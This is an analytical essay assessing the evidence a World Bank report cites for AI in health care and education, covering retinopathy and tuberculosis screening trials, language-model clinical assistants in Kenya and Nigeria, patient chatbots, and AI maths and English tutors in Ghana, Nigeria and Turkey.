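The WDR also uses the misleading phrase "AI-generated medical imaging". A camera produces the photograph, and the software only grades it. In chapter 5, the WDR describes the Rwandan system more accurately as "AI-generated image grading".

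### Whether patients go to the specialist

In Rwanda, researchers used AI to screen 823 people with diabetes at four facilities and flagged 275. They randomly assigned these 275 people to hear the result either at once or three to five days later, after human graders had looked at the eye photographs. Within 30 days, 51.5 per cent of those told at once had gone to the follow-up appointment, compared with 39.6 per cent of those told later.

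The World Bank team reports this as a 30.1 per cent increase in adherence to referrals. That is the correct relative increase, but the absolute increase was 11.9 percentage points, or one extra attendance for about every eight people flagged. The difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048). The software had flagged everyone in both groups, so the trial measured the effect of faster results, not better grading. Leigh and colleagues point out that a human grader could also give results on the spot. AI makes this practical where no grader is available.

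Leigh and colleagues reviewed six studies and found that patients were 1.89 times as likely to attend after AI screening, though they considered the evidence low-certainty. Three of the studies took place in the United States, only two were randomised, and several programmes added reminders, phone calls or extra advice. The largest gains came where clinics had previously referred every patient with diabetes without screening. In those studies, AI replaced a general recommendation to see an eye doctor with a specific warning; it did not replace a human grader.

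Stronger evidence came after the WDR. The London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine (LSHTM) and Tanzania's Kilimanjaro Christian Medical Centre ran a trial with 2,378 people in screening programmes at 24 hospitals. LSHTM announced the results on 13 October in *AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care* (2026). Under the protocol, *Artificial intelligence-supported diabetic retinopathy screening in Tanzania*, the researchers randomised individual patients. Those in the AI group got their result and face-to-face advice immediately, while the others got both by phone, typically two to four weeks later.

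Of the people with retinopathy that needed referral, 35.9 per cent in the AI group attended a specialist clinic within eight weeks, compared with 18.2 per cent in the standard group. The International Centre for Eye Health's *Artificial Intelligence for DR detection in LMICs* adds that those who attended took an average of 10.9 days in the AI group and 36.9 in the standard group. Patients in the standard group had less time left to travel once they knew their result, so a longer follow-up might narrow the gap. Face-to-face advice probably also accounts for some of the effect.

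The Tanzanian result suggests that how quickly patients get results can matter more than the choice of product. Replacing the least sensitive of the four systems in the table above with the most sensitive would find about 12 per cent more cases, whereas immediate results and advice nearly doubled attendance. But even in the AI group, 64 per cent of people who needed a specialist had not seen one after eight weeks. Transport, fees and lost wages, which software cannot remove, may explain much of that.

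None of these three trials measured whether patients kept their sight. Retinopathy usually takes years to damage vision, so researchers would have to follow many people for a long time. Early treatment does preserve sight, which is good reason to expect a benefit from AI screening, but the evidence so far covers only clinic attendance in Rwanda and Tanzania and treatment scheduling in Bangladesh.

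### Chest X-rays for tuberculosis

In 2021 the World Health Organization (WHO) recommended software as an alternative to human readers for screening chest X-rays for tuberculosis, but warned about cost, infrastructure and fairness. By 2025 several commercial products had passed its independent tests. No other medical use of AI in the WDR has this kind of international endorsement, though the endorsement covers accuracy, not whether a particular programme will save lives.

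The World Bank team cites a trial in Malawi as evidence that such screening helps patients start treatment. Researchers there offered X-rays with automated reading, alongside HIV screening, to people who had come to a primary health centre with symptoms. According to Garg and colleagues, patients started treatment sooner and the centre found more cases of tuberculosis and HIV, but the programme was not cost-effective over the trial's eight weeks. The World Bank team leaves out the finding on cost-effectiveness. That finding is weak evidence against the screening, because eight weeks is too short to count the years of life that treatment can save or the infections it can prevent. But the trial doesn't show that the screening was worth its cost either.

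Estimates of the effect on deaths come from models. *Artificial intelligence-assisted chest X-ray for tuberculosis case finding* describes an analysis for the Philippines, which projected that AI screening would find 1,197 more cases and prevent 55 deaths over ten years. The cost per year of healthy life saved was 43,376 pesos with AI and 47,667 with human readers, a difference of 9 per cent. The accuracy of such a projection depends on its assumptions about how many patients complete treatment.

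The World Bank team also reports that qXR was more accurate and cheaper than radiologists in an assessment for the Indian government, published as *Cost-effectiveness analysis of AI-assisted chest X-ray interpretation tools for TB screening* (Raval, Parmar and colleagues, 2025). The assessment gives qXR a sensitivity of 90.2 per cent and a specificity of 68.2 per cent, compared with 88.7 and 49.6 per cent for radiologists. These figures are averages of results from earlier studies, not measurements from the Indian clinics. The qXR averages draw on five studies, while those for radiologists draw on two sets of figures from a single study.

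That study tested qXR and human readers on the same 1,032 people. Both caught 95.5 per cent of cases, but qXR correctly cleared 48.7 per cent of the people without tuberculosis, compared with 42.2 per cent for the readers. The difference in specificity was therefore 6.5 percentage points in this direct comparison and almost 19 in the averages. *Deep learning, computer-aided radiography reading for tuberculosis*, another study in the qXR average, found that the software caught 71 per cent of cases at an Indian hospital and radiologists caught 56 per cent. The evidence suggests that qXR reads these X-rays at least as well as radiologists do, but does not establish that it is better by the margin in the assessment.

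### Why software looked cheap in India and expensive in Nigeria

Raval and colleagues put the cost of reading one X-ray at 100 rupees ($1.21) for a radiologist and 30 rupees ($0.36) for qXR. A second product, Genki, cost 22 rupees. In Nigeria, the World Bank team notes, adding X-rays and qXR to questions about symptoms found only eight more cases and raised costs considerably. The two results are compatible because the researchers made different comparisons:

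| | India | Nigeria |
|---|---|---|
| With AI | Software reads an X-ray | X-ray, software and questions about symptoms |
| Without AI | Radiologist reads the same X-ray | Questions about symptoms |
| X-ray machine included in the cost? | No | Yes |
| Result with AI | $0.36 per reading | $65,704 for 85 confirmed cases |
| Result without AI | $1.21 per reading | $48,939 for 77 confirmed cases |

In India the clinics were already taking X-rays, so the software only had to cost less than a radiologist's time. In Nigeria a mobile team held 66 camps for nomadic communities, using a $75,000 battery-powered X-ray machine and a $9,000 software licence. John, Abdulkarim and colleagues, who ran the camps and described them in *Comparing tuberculosis symptom screening to chest X-ray with artificial intelligence* (2023), chose the equipment because it could work without mains electricity. The alternative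 was to ask people whether they had a cough, fever, night sweats or weight loss, which costs almost nothing.

By a rough calculation, the Indian saving would have helped the camps little. They screened 5,297 people, and at Indian prices, using software instead of a radiologist to read all the X-rays would have saved about $4,500. Adding X-rays and software to the questions cost $16,765, or about $2,100 for each of the eight extra cases.

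The Nigerian result is less discouraging than the World Bank team's summary implies, because it compares X-rays with a very inclusive set of questions that classed 58 per cent of the people at the camps as possible cases. Tuberculosis programmes have often looked only for a cough of two weeks or more. That rule would have found 34 cases at $1,198 each, while the full combination of questions, X-rays and software found 85 at $773 each. Garg and colleagues therefore still recommend that programmes consider X-rays with AI, although in their figures asking about any symptom was the cheapest way to find a case, at $636.

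The ranking could differ elsewhere for two reasons. First, only about 10 per cent of the confirmed cases in the camps had no symptoms. Garg and colleagues estimate that screening by X-ray alone would cost the same per case as asking about symptoms if this share reached about 30 per cent. Surveys suggest that roughly half of people with infectious tuberculosis have no symptoms, according to *Resources to implement general population mobile chest x-ray screening for tuberculosis*, a costing study from Uganda. Second, only 29 per cent of the people with symptoms in the camps gave a sputum sample, compared with 96 per cent of those with a suspicious X-ray. If more people with symptoms had given one, the questions might have found more cases, but more tests would have been needed.

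The cost per use also depends on the number of users, because set-up costs are high. Reading an X-ray with another product, CAD4TB, costs as little as $0.25 in busy programmes, according to *Can we optimise the TB response amid funding constraints*. In the Nigerian analysis, equipment's share of the total cost fell from about 15 to 9 per cent when the equipment was assumed to last ten years instead of five.

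The estimated saving in India has weak points. Raval and colleagues got most of the software's cost data from its manufacturers. They also assumed that a radiologist spends five minutes on each X-ray, and most of the saving would disappear if it took two. Places without a radiologist have no salary to save, and the benefit there is that X-rays get read.

Their summary figures are less reliable than the cost per reading. They report that qXR saves 9,865 rupees for each additional case interpreted and that Genki costs an extra 11,287, even though Genki is the cheaper of the two. Genki looks expensive because it read more X-rays, and their model compares total costs for groups of different sizes (6,281 people for qXR, 93,486 for Genki and 2,731 for radiologists). The model also has about 85 per cent of people testing positive, whereas in Nigeria 15 per cent reached the lower threshold. *Artificial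 intelligence-assisted chest X-ray for tuberculosis case finding* nevertheless repeats the qXR figure, describing it as a saving per case detected.

The World Bank team describes the software as most attractive in hospitals that already X-ray people for tuberculosis. Where a government would have to buy the machines, it should weigh spending on the software against cheaper ways of finding cases, including better screening questions and more sputum tests.

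### Coughs and malaria tests

A tool that could detect tuberculosis from the sound of a cough would avoid the cost of an X-ray machine. Cough Against TB, the offline phone app from the Indian non-profit institute Wadhwani AI, is meant to do this.

The developer says the app finds nine in ten cases, a sensitivity of about 90 per cent, as in the worked example. If its specificity, which the developer did not report, were also 90 per cent, screening 10,000 people of whom 1 per cent had tuberculosis would produce 11 false alarms for each case it found. If specificity were 50 per cent, there would be 55, and the app would send about half of healthy people for a sputum test. The WHO's recommendation does not cover the app, because it applies to software that reads chest X-rays. An independent test that reported both sensitivity and specificity would be inexpensive compared with a national programme,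 and governments should wait for one.

In Kenya, drug shops and pharmacies use image recognition for a simpler job, checking the results of malaria tests. Governments and donors subsidise malaria drugs, but the low prices encourage people to take the drugs for any fever, which wastes money. Limiting the subsidy to people who test positive would solve this if the funder could trust the results that shops report. Because the software checks each customer's result, the programme can direct its incentives to people who are infected.

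Software that reads malaria tests makes it cheap to check many shops that might otherwise have a reason to report false results. It does not make up for a missing specialist, since reading the test takes little expertise. The World Bank team reports that more customers took a test before treatment and that the cost of treatment per person who tested positive fell, though chapter 5 does not give the size of either effect. Here too, the consequences depend on the type of mistake: a false positive wastes a subsidy, while a false negative could make a sick person pay full price for the drug or go without it.

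## Medical advice from language models

The World Bank team supports software that reads medical images in clinics but considers language models for the health workers there "not yet a priority", because studies in real clinics had produced mixed results by early 2026. The team doesn't doubt the models' medical knowledge. By 2024 the models rivalled general physicians at diagnosing simulated patients. They can also work without training on local patient records, which many clinics do not keep.

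### From the health worker's notes to the alert

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Its staff are mostly clinical officers, who study for three years and then work under supervision for one. Their electronic records include an assistant called AI Consult, which Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe in detail:

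1. The officer examines the patient and types the complaint, vital signs and history into the record.
2. Each time the officer leaves an important field, such as the diagnosis, the software sends the notes so far to a language model. It adds instructions, a summary of clinical guidelines and a few worked examples.
3. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action.
4. Green appears as a tick. Yellow appears as a bell that the officer may open. Red opens a window that the officer must acknowledge before continuing.
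5. The officer accepts, changes or ignores the suggestion.

A red alert might flag an unnecessary antibiotic. In an earlier version, officers had to press a button to get advice, and they did so in only about 60 per cent of visits. Penda also tried running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but this was often too late, because the officer had already explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Officers also start to ignore the alerts if there are too many.

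The model works only from what the officer has typed. It can detect a missing temperature, and Penda has instructed it to raise a red alert when vital signs are missing from the notes. But if nobody checks a feverish child for a stiff neck, the notes may look complete, and the model will have no basis for flagging meningitis.

Medical advice also depends on local disease patterns. As in tuberculosis screening, a positive result is more likely to be a false alarm when the disease is rare, so a positive malaria test is weaker evidence in the dry season than in the rainy season. An experienced local doctor knows how common malaria is in each season, but a model has to get this from its instructions, and few clinics have current figures to include.

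### Two studies of the same Kenyan assistant

In chapter 5, the World Bank team writes that an assistant in "a clinical trial in Kenya" improved documentation and adherence to guidelines but did not significantly improve clinical outcomes. For this, the chapter's notes cite two studies of AI Consult at Penda, both of which used OpenAI's GPT-4o. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) report the trial in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. In the earlier study, by Korom and colleagues, Penda gave the tool to half of its clinicians.

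| | Korom and colleagues | Agweyu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 39,849 | 9,347 |
| Clinicians | 106 | 103 |
| Quality of care, judged from the notes | 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with AI | Diagnosis and treatment plan more often appropriate with AI |
| What happened to patients | 3.8% not feeling better with AI, 4.3% without | Treatment failed for 2.2% with AI, 2.0% without |
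| Was the difference for patients statistically significant? | No | No |

Agweyu and colleagues randomised clinical officers and telephoned patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. Treatment failures included patients returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care or having a missed diagnosis. Six family physicians judged the reported events without knowing whether the officer had used AI.

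The raw failure rate was slightly higher with AI, but after the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with AI. The likely explanation is that the two groups were spread differently across the clinics. The Zimmerman clinic had 23 per cent of the AI patients and 9 per cent of the others, while the Pipeline clinic had 2 per cent of the AI patients and 13 per cent of the others. The adjusted estimate is still uncertain, since its confidence interval runs from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher.

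The best estimate is 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to 1 more. The trial was large enough to detect a halving of failures, from 2 to 1 per cent, but could easily have missed a smaller benefit. The World Bank team's wording, "did not significantly improve", is therefore accurate, but it does not show that the assistant had no effect.

The World Bank's claim about guidelines, for which it gives drug choice and dosage as examples, is harder to support with the trial by Agweyu and colleagues. They found no clear difference in how often officers prescribed antibiotics correctly or malaria drugs incorrectly. Korom and colleagues provide better support, having found fewer inappropriate medications. They also found 32 per cent fewer errors in taking the patient's history, which suggests that an assistant can fill some of the gaps in the notes it depends on.

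Seventeen of the 18 people who wrote that earlier paper worked for Penda or OpenAI. Independent physicians rated the visits, which makes bias less likely, but they relied on the clinicians' notes. Experts in the trial also judged quality from the notes, and officers could copy the model's suggestions into them. Some of the improvement could therefore be better writing rather than better care. Korom and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 grade the visits. Its ratings showed a 22 per cent reduction in treatment errors, compared with 13 per cent in the physicians' ratings, which is a reason to be cautious about using one language model to judge another.

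An older tool at Penda had a larger effect on a narrower measure. In 2019 and 2020 the company added ordinary decision trees to its records, with reminders for a few common conditions, and ran other quality programmes at the same time. Adherence to guidelines rose from 40 to over 90 per cent within a year. Penda moved on to language models because the reminders covered so few conditions, but a clinic without such reminders could reasonably start with them.

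Agweyu and colleagues put the model's fee at Penda at 4 cents per patient, which would come to about $15,000 a year for a network with 1,000 visits a day. Spending on antibiotics was 15 cents per patient lower with AI, although this comes from an analysis that the researchers added after the trial. The model's fees were low, whereas the World Bank team describes assistants based on language models as "particularly expensive to run at scale". Electronic records, computers, internet access and months of engineering cost more than the model, and most public clinics would have to pay for these first.

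### A second opinion in Kano

In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) tested whether better notes mean better care. They followed 660 visits to two private clinics in Kano, northern Nigeria. A community health extension worker, who has a three-year diploma, saw each patient first and drafted a plan. A language model commented on the draft, and the worker could revise it. A physician then examined the same patient independently and provided the actual treatment.

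The physician later rated both versions of the worker's plan without being told which one involved AI. The researchers also offered tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms, including those nobody had thought to test. No patient received treatment based on the model's advice, so the study measures the quality of plans and does not directly measure recovery.

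There was plenty to correct. The physicians found at least one error in 64 per cent of the workers' first drafts and a missing diagnosis in 43 per cent. With AI, the share with an error fell by less than one percentage point, and the share with a missing diagnosis did not change. Missing medications became slightly less common, by 2.5 points. The laboratory results show much the same:

| | Malaria | Urinary tract infection | Anaemia |
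|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with an abnormal result | 15 | 15 | 49 |
| Of these, worker ordered the test | 13 | 2 | 4 |
| Worker with AI ordered it | 12 | 3 | 5 |
| Physician ordered it | 9 | 3 | 4 |
| Unneeded tests, worker | 300 | 25 | 37 |
| Unneeded tests, worker with AI | 278 | 38 | 60 |
| Unneeded tests, physician | 129 | 11 | 16 |

An unneeded test is one that came back normal or that a worker ordered for somebody without symptoms. Across the three conditions, the workers' plans would have caught 19 of 79 abnormal results without AI and 20 with it, which supports the World Bank team's statement that the model did not reliably identify missed diagnoses. But the physicians caught only 16, so on this measure the workers did no worse than the doctors whose judgement is the standard elsewhere in the study. The physicians did order far fewer tests, however.

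The one lost malaria case was a human mistake. The model's advice was to confirm a positive malaria test before starting treatment, but the worker deleted the test from the plan and kept the drug.

### Good and bad advice

The model suggested 3.8 changes per patient. About 53 per cent would have brought the worker's plan closer to the physician's, 35 per cent would have moved it further away, and the effect of the rest was unclear. Workers acted on about a third of them. Dividing the suggestions they followed by the suggestions they received gives the share followed for each kind:

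| Subject of the suggestion | Followed, if closer to the physician's plan | Followed, if further away |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 52% | 35% |
| Laboratory tests | 48% | 45% |
| Advice to the patient | 34% | 11% |
| History and examination | 24% | 23% |
| All | 37% | 34% |

The World Bank team concludes that the workers "were not effective at distinguishing good from bad advice". This is fair for the overall figures and for laboratory tests, but too harsh for drugs and advice to patients, where workers clearly favoured the better suggestions. The figures are approximate, because Abaluck and colleagues used GPT-5 to classify the suggestions and a physician's plan can also be wrong.

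The workers were very satisfied with the model. They said it helped them provide better care in 95 per cent of visits and reported an error in only 0.5 per cent, possibly because reporting one meant extra paperwork. At the end of the study, however, 56 per cent of the workers agreed that the advice had contained errors. A ministry that judged a pilot by asking its staff would have learned very little about whether the tool worked.

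Reviewers who see only the notes can mislead too. Academic doctors in Kano reviewed the plans for 59 patients, whom the researchers had chosen mainly because the physicians who examined them saw serious errors or large changes. The academic doctors found that the share of plans with errors was 16 percentage points lower with AI. For the same patients, the examining physicians found a drop of only 4 points, which could be chance. Most of the disagreement seems to be about patients with high blood pressure, which the academic doctors thought more worth treating than the physicians did.

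The model's instructions were to treat high blood pressure as a low priority unless there were signs of severe heart disease. But the first item in the researchers' published sample answer, for a patient with joint pain, is to measure the patient's blood pressure again and treat it if it stays high. The tool did best with these reviewers partly because it departed from what the clinic had asked for. The academic doctors may be right about the long-term danger, or the local physicians may be right that such patients would not keep taking the drugs.

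### Why the advice went wrong

The World Bank team suggests two causes: the model depends on the worker's record of the patient, and it lacks local and seasonal information about disease. Abaluck and colleagues tested the first by running the model again with the worker's plans but the physician's description of each patient. Suggestions about tests that agreed with the physician rose from 0.37 to 0.47 per patient, and those that disagreed fell from 0.49 to 0.42. Suggestions about drugs hardly changed, and the model still made more than one suggestion per patient that moved the plan away from the physician's. Incomplete notes were therefore part of the problem but probably not most of it, unless the physicians' notes were also poor.

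Another way around poor notes is to record the consultation. *Assessing the potential utility of large language models* (Menon, Shimelash and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan to test this with community health workers in two Rwandan districts, Nyabihu and Musanze. A model would read transcripts of the conversations and decide whether each patient needed a referral. The researchers would then compare the model's and the health worker's decisions with those of an expert panel, according to a summary of the same title by PATH, the health organisation involved in the study. Nearly a quarter of these recordings proved unusable. The study did not change anyone's care, so it could show whether the model's decisions were sound but not whether patients would benefit from them.

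Laboratory tests are the clearest example of missing local knowledge. The imported tool that ordered too many tests in Nigeria was an earlier version of the Kano assistant. *An LLM's Medical Testing Recommendations in a Nigerian Clinic* (McPeak, Sautmann and colleagues, 2024) describes that version. All five researchers behind the later study also worked on this one, so the two studies are successive stages of one project and not independent evidence. One of the five, the World Bank economist Anja Sautmann, also co-wrote the review of AI for frontline health workers listed among the WDR's background papers. This overlap gives little reason for distrust, because the team reported disappointing results for its own tool.

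After the pilot, the team rewrote the instructions to discourage unnecessary testing, and this seems to have worked where the rules were strict. The new instructions allowed a malaria test only if nothing else explained the fever, and malaria tests fell. They recommended an anaemia test for chronic tiredness or dizziness, which are common complaints, and anaemia tests rose. They gave no specific rule for urinary tract infections, and tests for those rose too. The instructions also did not mention the season, although the study took place in the dry months, when malaria is rare. Fewer than 3 per cent of patients had it.

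### Would a newer model do better?

The best reason to doubt the World Bank team's verdict is that these results are already old. Patients visited the Kano and Penda clinics between January and July 2025. OpenAI has released several generations of models since then, and Agweyu and colleagues describe their findings as a benchmark for one moment. Penda chose GPT-4o partly because reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were too slow for a busy consultation. A current model might be faster and more accurate.

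Research from 2026 supports this view only indirectly. Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026) collected 5,609 questions from 101 Rwandan community health workers for *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, and compared the answers of five models with those of local clinicians. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison in Kenya with 507 written cases and models that included GPT-4.1 and o3, both newer than the one in the Penda trial. Agweyu and colleagues regard such tests as evidence of potential. But the tests leave out a large part of the work in a clinic, which is deciding which facts matter, because whoever writes the question has already done that.

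The clinical studies published in 2026 do not settle the matter. The Penda trial's results were published almost a year after its last patient enrolled, and any trial that takes this long will report on a superseded model. *Human-supervised, large language model-based clinical decision support aligned to national newborn protocols* (Kuria, Kamau and colleagues, 2026) was an early-stage evaluation of an assistant for newborn care in two public facilities in Kenya. Agweyu and colleagues cite two other randomised trials from 2026. Both tested chatbots, one of them for moving patients from primary to specialist care, which is a different task.

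A better model would probably help most in Kano, where over a third of the suggestions moved plans in the wrong direction. It should also follow instructions more closely, keep its answers short and recommend fewer pointless tests. Adding the season and the current malaria rate to the instructions would help any model.

At Penda, experts reviewed 1,000 of the model's outputs behind red alerts and rated 92 per cent of them as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 20 per cent of cases, partly in 57 per cent and not at all in 23 per cent. The experts thought the officers' response was justified in only 28 per cent of cases. Raising the share of safe and appropriate advice from 92 to 100 per cent would do little for patients whose officers did not follow good advice.

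A better model still can't examine a patient, supply a missing drug or make somebody return for a check-up. Only about 20 in 1,000 Penda patients had a treatment failure without AI, so even a perfect assistant could have prevented no more than 20 failures per 1,000 patients. The possible gain may be larger in public clinics with weaker care, but those clinics are also the least likely to have electronic notes for the model to read.

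A phone line may be more practical for health workers without a computer. PATH's *New trial in Nigeria evaluates voice-based hotline* describes a service for extension workers, many of whom have no smart device or internet access. The worker would describe the case aloud, and the model's advice would still be based only on what the worker noticed and mentioned.

The low fee is a good argument for more research. If the best estimate from the Penda trial is right, spending 4 cents per patient on model fees would prevent 5 failures per 1,000 patients, or $8 per failure prevented. Agweyu and colleagues calculate that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest effects on rare events such as death or hospital admission. Most research teams could not enrol that many patients, but a large public programme could.

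The Borgen Project reports that in January 2026, five months before the Penda trial was published, the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced a joint investment of $50 million to bring AI tools to primary care workers in 1,000 clinics. If the organisers introduced the tools to clinics in a random order, with some starting a year before others, about 100 patients from each clinic would be enough for a trial of the necessary size. Most of the additional cost would be for following up the patients.

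### Chatbots for patients

Patients can also question a model directly. They describe their own symptoms, so nothing gets lost in a health worker's notes, but no trained person checks the model's answers for mistakes.

Jacaranda Health has reported a trial in 40 facilities of PROMPTS, its text-message service that answers Kenyan mothers' questions in Swahili. As with the study by Penda and OpenAI, the organisation reporting the result also runs the service. A trial that compares facilities with and without PROMPTS can measure the value of the whole service. To isolate the language model's contribution, researchers would have to compare PROMPTS with a cheaper service that sends the same mothers standard messages. A health ministry should also ask how often the software fails to recognise an emergency, such as a message about heavy bleeding, just as it should ask how often image screening misses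 cases. An average satisfaction score would not show these failures.

The World Bank team is more positive about chatbots that inform people about vaccines, and says these chatbots can significantly increase uptake. One of the two studies it cites is a randomised trial of a chatbot for parents deciding whether their daughters should have the vaccine against human papillomavirus, the main cause of cervical cancer. Such a chatbot is easier to evaluate than one that gives general medical advice, because it has to cover only one subject, its makers can check the likely questions in advance, and researchers can count how many girls get vaccinated.

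The team also cites a 2026 paper on Mexico by the economists Manuela Angelucci, Raissa Fábregas and Antonia Vazquez as evidence that a chatbot can improve mental health at low cost. The chatbot guides users through exercises based on cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to notice and change unhelpful thoughts and habits. Chapter 5 does not give the size of the improvement or the price.

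The Mexican result is compatible with the disappointing ones from clinics. AI Consult had to improve on a trained clinical officer, whereas many people with depression or anxiety have no therapist, so even a modest tool can help them. The exercises also follow a set programme, which leaves a model less room for error than an open-ended diagnosis does. But some users will be in danger of harming themselves, and a government offering such a chatbot would need people available to take over those conversations in places where therapists are already scarce.

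## Tutoring pupils by text message and chatbot

The World Bank team is more confident in AI that teaches than in language models that give medical advice. An AI tutor is software that explains a topic to one pupil, sets questions and responds to the answers.

Human tutoring takes a lot of time. The team defines high-impact tutoring as three to five sessions a week of at least 30 to 60 minutes each, in groups of no more than four pupils. A class of 40, split into ten groups, would need at least 15 hours of a tutor's time every week.

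Tutors can teach pupils what they are ready to learn, but many school systems follow a curriculum that is too hard for most of the class. In an approach called Teaching at the Right Level, schools group children by what they can already do instead of by age. This improved learning in randomised trials in India, Kenya and Botswana, according to *Effective and Scalable Math Support* (Henkel, Horne-Robinson and colleagues, 2024). Software can do something similar by choosing exercises for each pupil. *Education Technology* (Singh, Navarro-Sola and Oreopoulos, 2025), a review of evidence from developing countries, also associates regular practice at the right level with promising results.

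### A session with Rori

Henkel and colleagues tested Rori, a mathematics tutor that pupils reach through WhatsApp. Rising Academies, a school network based in Ghana, created it. The course has more than 500 very short lessons, each covering one skill from an international set of standards. A session works as follows:

1. Rori sends a brief explanation of the skill.
2. Rori sets a practice question, and the pupil types an answer.
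3. Software works out what the pupil meant and checks the answer.
4. If the pupil is struggling, Rori sends a hint and then, if necessary, a worked solution.
5. After a series of questions that build on one another, the pupil moves on to the next lesson.

Only part of Rori is generative AI. Its lessons follow a script, according to Spotlight 1, the WDR's short chapter on small AI. Language models and other language software help Rori understand what pupils type, so they can answer in ordinary words instead of pressing buttons, and also chat about their goals and how they learn. In a fully generative tutor, the model would write the explanations too, which is the main advantage over scripted systems that Brookings describes in *What the research shows about generative AI in tutoring*.

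Henkel and colleagues do not report how much of a typical session used a language model, so their trial can't separate the model's contribution from that of 500 well-ordered lessons. The same course with buttons instead of a language model might work nearly as well, but the trial did not compare the two.

The World Bank team describes Rori as tutoring "by text message on basic phones". That is slightly misleading, because Rori uses WhatsApp, which needs mobile data and won't run on a phone that can only make calls and send ordinary text messages.

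### The trial in Ghana

Henkel and colleagues chose 11 similar Rising Academies schools and randomly assigned five to use Rori and six to carry on as before. Pupils at the five schools used Rori on their own in two 30-minute sessions a week during study hall, with a teacher in the room to solve technical problems. All the pupils took the same 35-question test in early February and late August 2023. The researchers count this period as eight months, but it is slightly less than seven.

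| | Rori | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Schools | 5 | 6 |
| Pupils who took the first test | 336 | 301 |
| Pupils who took both tests | 236 | 241 |
| Average score in February | 20.29 | 20.20 |
| Average score in August | 25.42 | 22.32 |
| Average gain | 5.13 | 2.12 |

Pupils with Rori improved by about three more correct answers than the others. The standard deviation of the scores was a little over eight questions, so the effect size was 0.36, which is large for an education programme.

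The Rori group practised mathematics for an extra hour a week, while the comparison group had its usual study hall. Some of the gain may therefore come from the extra practice, which an exercise book could also have provided.

The result is also less certain than it looks. Henkel and colleagues report that if Rori had no effect, a difference this large would arise less than one time in 1,000. Their calculation treats the 477 pupils as independent, but they randomised 11 schools, and pupils at the same school share teachers and a head. There are only 462 ways to choose five schools out of 11, so even if all five Rori schools had beaten all six others, chance alone would produce that result about one time in 462. If differences between schools accounted for a tenth of the variation in pupils' progress (an assumed figure), the result would just miss the usual standard of statistical significance.

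About 30 per cent of the Rori group missed the second test, compared with 20 per cent of the comparison group, mostly because of irregular attendance. Those who missed it had started with lower scores. This could affect the estimate if they would also have progressed more slowly, although Henkel and colleagues argue that it can't, since they measure each pupil's progress. In the least favourable case, the comparison group kept slow learners whom the Rori group lost. If progress follows a bell curve, the true difference would then be about 1.5 questions, an effect size of 0.19.

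The test results may understate the benefit. The test covered material from grades 3 to 5, and some older pupils already had full marks in February, so their scores could not rise.

Rising Academies built Rori and ran all the schools, and one of the four researchers, Hannah Horne-Robinson, worked there. Owen Henkel was at the University of Oxford and Amanda Lee was at J-PAL North America, which specialises in randomised trials. The paper gives no affiliation for the fourth, Nessie Kozhakhmetova. Rising Academies' involvement is a good reason for an outside team to repeat the trial in schools that the network does not run, as the researchers recommend.

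The researchers say the yearly cost of adding one more pupil could be "as low as" five dollars. That covers language model fees, mobile data and the phone, but not developing Rori or paying the teacher in the room. The phone is affordable only because pupils share it. For example, a $60 phone that lasted three years and served 20 pupils would cost $1 per pupil a year.

### An after-school chatbot in Nigeria

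In *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues (2025) tested a general-purpose chatbot, rather than a scripted course, in Nigeria. Pupils in their first year of senior secondary school practised English for six weeks with Microsoft Copilot, which ran on GPT-4. The 12 after-school sessions took place in Benin City, according to Jaiyeola's *AI seen reducing students' two-year work to six weeks*. Teachers guided the pupils, suggested further prompts and led a short reflection at the end of each session, ICTworks reports.

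De Simone and colleagues found an effect of 0.31 standard deviations on a test of English, digital skills and knowledge of AI. The effect on English alone, their main outcome, was 0.23. The lower figure is the better guide for a ministry that wants to improve English, because pupils who use a chatbot for six weeks will probably learn something about AI even if their English doesn't improve. The World Bank team nevertheless uses the 0.31 in its average for AI tutoring. It also includes an effect of 0.21 on a third-term exam, which suggests that pupils learned more than how to answer the researchers' own test.

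Both a language model and human teachers did far more of the teaching in Nigeria than in Ghana, and the Nigerian sessions also gave pupils more time on English. The Nigerian trial is therefore good evidence for a supervised after-school programme that uses a chatbot, but it provides little evidence about letting pupils use one unsupervised.

De Simone and five colleagues, all World Bank staff, conducted the study, so the WDR relies partly on its own institution's research. San Martin and Sajid (2025), who checked *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* for the Bank, reran the code and reproduced every table and figure. This makes a mistake in the published numbers unlikely, but only a new trial could establish whether the programme works as well in another city.

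### When pupils lose the chatbot

In Ghana and Nigeria, researchers compared pupils who had used AI with pupils who had not. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) also compared two kinds of chatbot, among nearly 1,000 pupils in about 50 classrooms at a large Turkish high school. The pupils had four 90-minute mathematics sessions in autumn 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*.

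One group practised with an ordinary chatbot much like ChatGPT. Another had a version that included advice from teachers and gave hints instead of answers, as Knowledge at Wharton explains. A third group had only textbooks and other traditional materials. Afterwards, all three took a test without AI. KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* gives the results, relative to the pupils who never had AI:

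| | Practice problems solved | Score on the later test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% more | 17% worse |
| Chatbot that gave hints | 127% more | About the same |

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, described the pupils as using the ordinary chatbot as a "crutch". The hints prevented most of the harm but didn't improve test scores, even though pupils who received them solved more than twice as many practice problems as those who worked alone. A company can easily collect practice scores from its own software, but in this case they would have badly misled a school. Any trial of a tutor should therefore test pupils after taking the tutor away.

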